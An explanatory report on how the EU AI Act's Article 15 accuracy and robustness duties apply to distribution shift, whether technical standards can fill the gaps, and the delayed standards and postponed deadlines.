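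The European Commission's instructions to standards bodies define "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform its intended task and distinguish it from "statistical accuracy" (quoted in Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). Companies therefore have to choose suitable metrics and justify them. They also have to document the accuracy they expect, both overall and for relevant groups of people. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) adds that a system's instructions for use must include information about its robustness and the limits of that robustness.

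Group results can help predict how a model will perform under some shifts. A clinic that uses a detector for melanoma, a skin cancer, can reweight the group results to match its own mix of patients. But they would not help it predict how the detector would perform with a different camera.

A company could meet the duty to report overall and group results without stating whether its test data were ID or OOD. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that the test set must represent the people on whom doctors will use the system. They say the most common way to make one is to divide a dataset so that the training and test sets have the same proportions of, say, men and women. This produces an ID test, which represents the intended patients only if the original dataset did.

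Other legal and technical work differs on what a company should check. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses robustness under Article 15 mainly as resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass a system's safeguards, and covers other kinds of robustness separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes data drift, and recommends that assessors check whether a company monitors changes in the data distribution and evaluates the system under those changes. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Article into questions for companies. One is whether the instructions for use document the accuracy metrics, and a company that had measured only in-distribution accuracy could answer yes.

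### Whether technical standards can fill the gap

Tamponi and colleagues criticise Article 15 for setting goals without metrics or acceptable thresholds. They argue that "robustness" has no testable meaning until one specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. They compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. One team tested a kidney cancer network against deliberate attacks on the images. Another trained a tuberculosis network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams could say they had tested robustness, but neither result would predict the other. The second test also changed more than the country, because the American dataset included other lung abnormalities as well as signs of tuberculosis.

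There is a good case for leaving such details out of the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that EU product law normally states the results products must achieve and leaves the technical means to standards, which experts can update as technology changes. A single accuracy threshold would make little sense for both a melanoma detector and a program that sorts job applications. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, are legally presumed to comply, but they can also show compliance in another way.

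But the same approach to product law expects the legal requirements to be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. "An appropriate level" seems too vague for that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also doubt that standards will supply the missing thresholds. They expect standards to describe procedures and leave most decisions about acceptable error to companies. Standards bodies usually avoid value judgements, such as how many missed melanomas are worth accepting to spare other patients unnecessary examinations, and scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates across different uses.

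Tamponi and colleagues are more hopeful about standards for particular fields. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more detailed ones for areas such as healthcare, and a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks. This would suit distribution shift, because experts in medical imaging know which changes of scanner or patient population are likely. The difficulty is that the proposal would require many standards. The Commission's research centre has called for a small set of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

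Much of this dispute is about thresholds, which a standard could avoid setting. It could instead require every company to report its model's accuracy separately on data like the training data and on data from a new site, and to describe how the two datasets differ. Each hospital could then decide whether the drop was acceptable. The standard would still have to define a new site, but that is easier to agree on than an acceptable number of missed cancers.

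### Late standards and postponed duties

The European standards bodies were supposed to deliver the AI Act's standards by 30 April 2025. By late 2025, Tamponi and colleagues reported that completion had been delayed to early 2026. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard that explained the accuracy requirement. The draft prEN 18229-2 covers both accuracy and robustness and should explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics. ISO and IEC also plan a third part of the 24029 series, on distribution shift and adversarial robustness. The existing first part is an overview of methods, so it can't be used to determine what Article 15 requires.

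The EU has meanwhile given companies more time to comply. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council had approved changes to the Act in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
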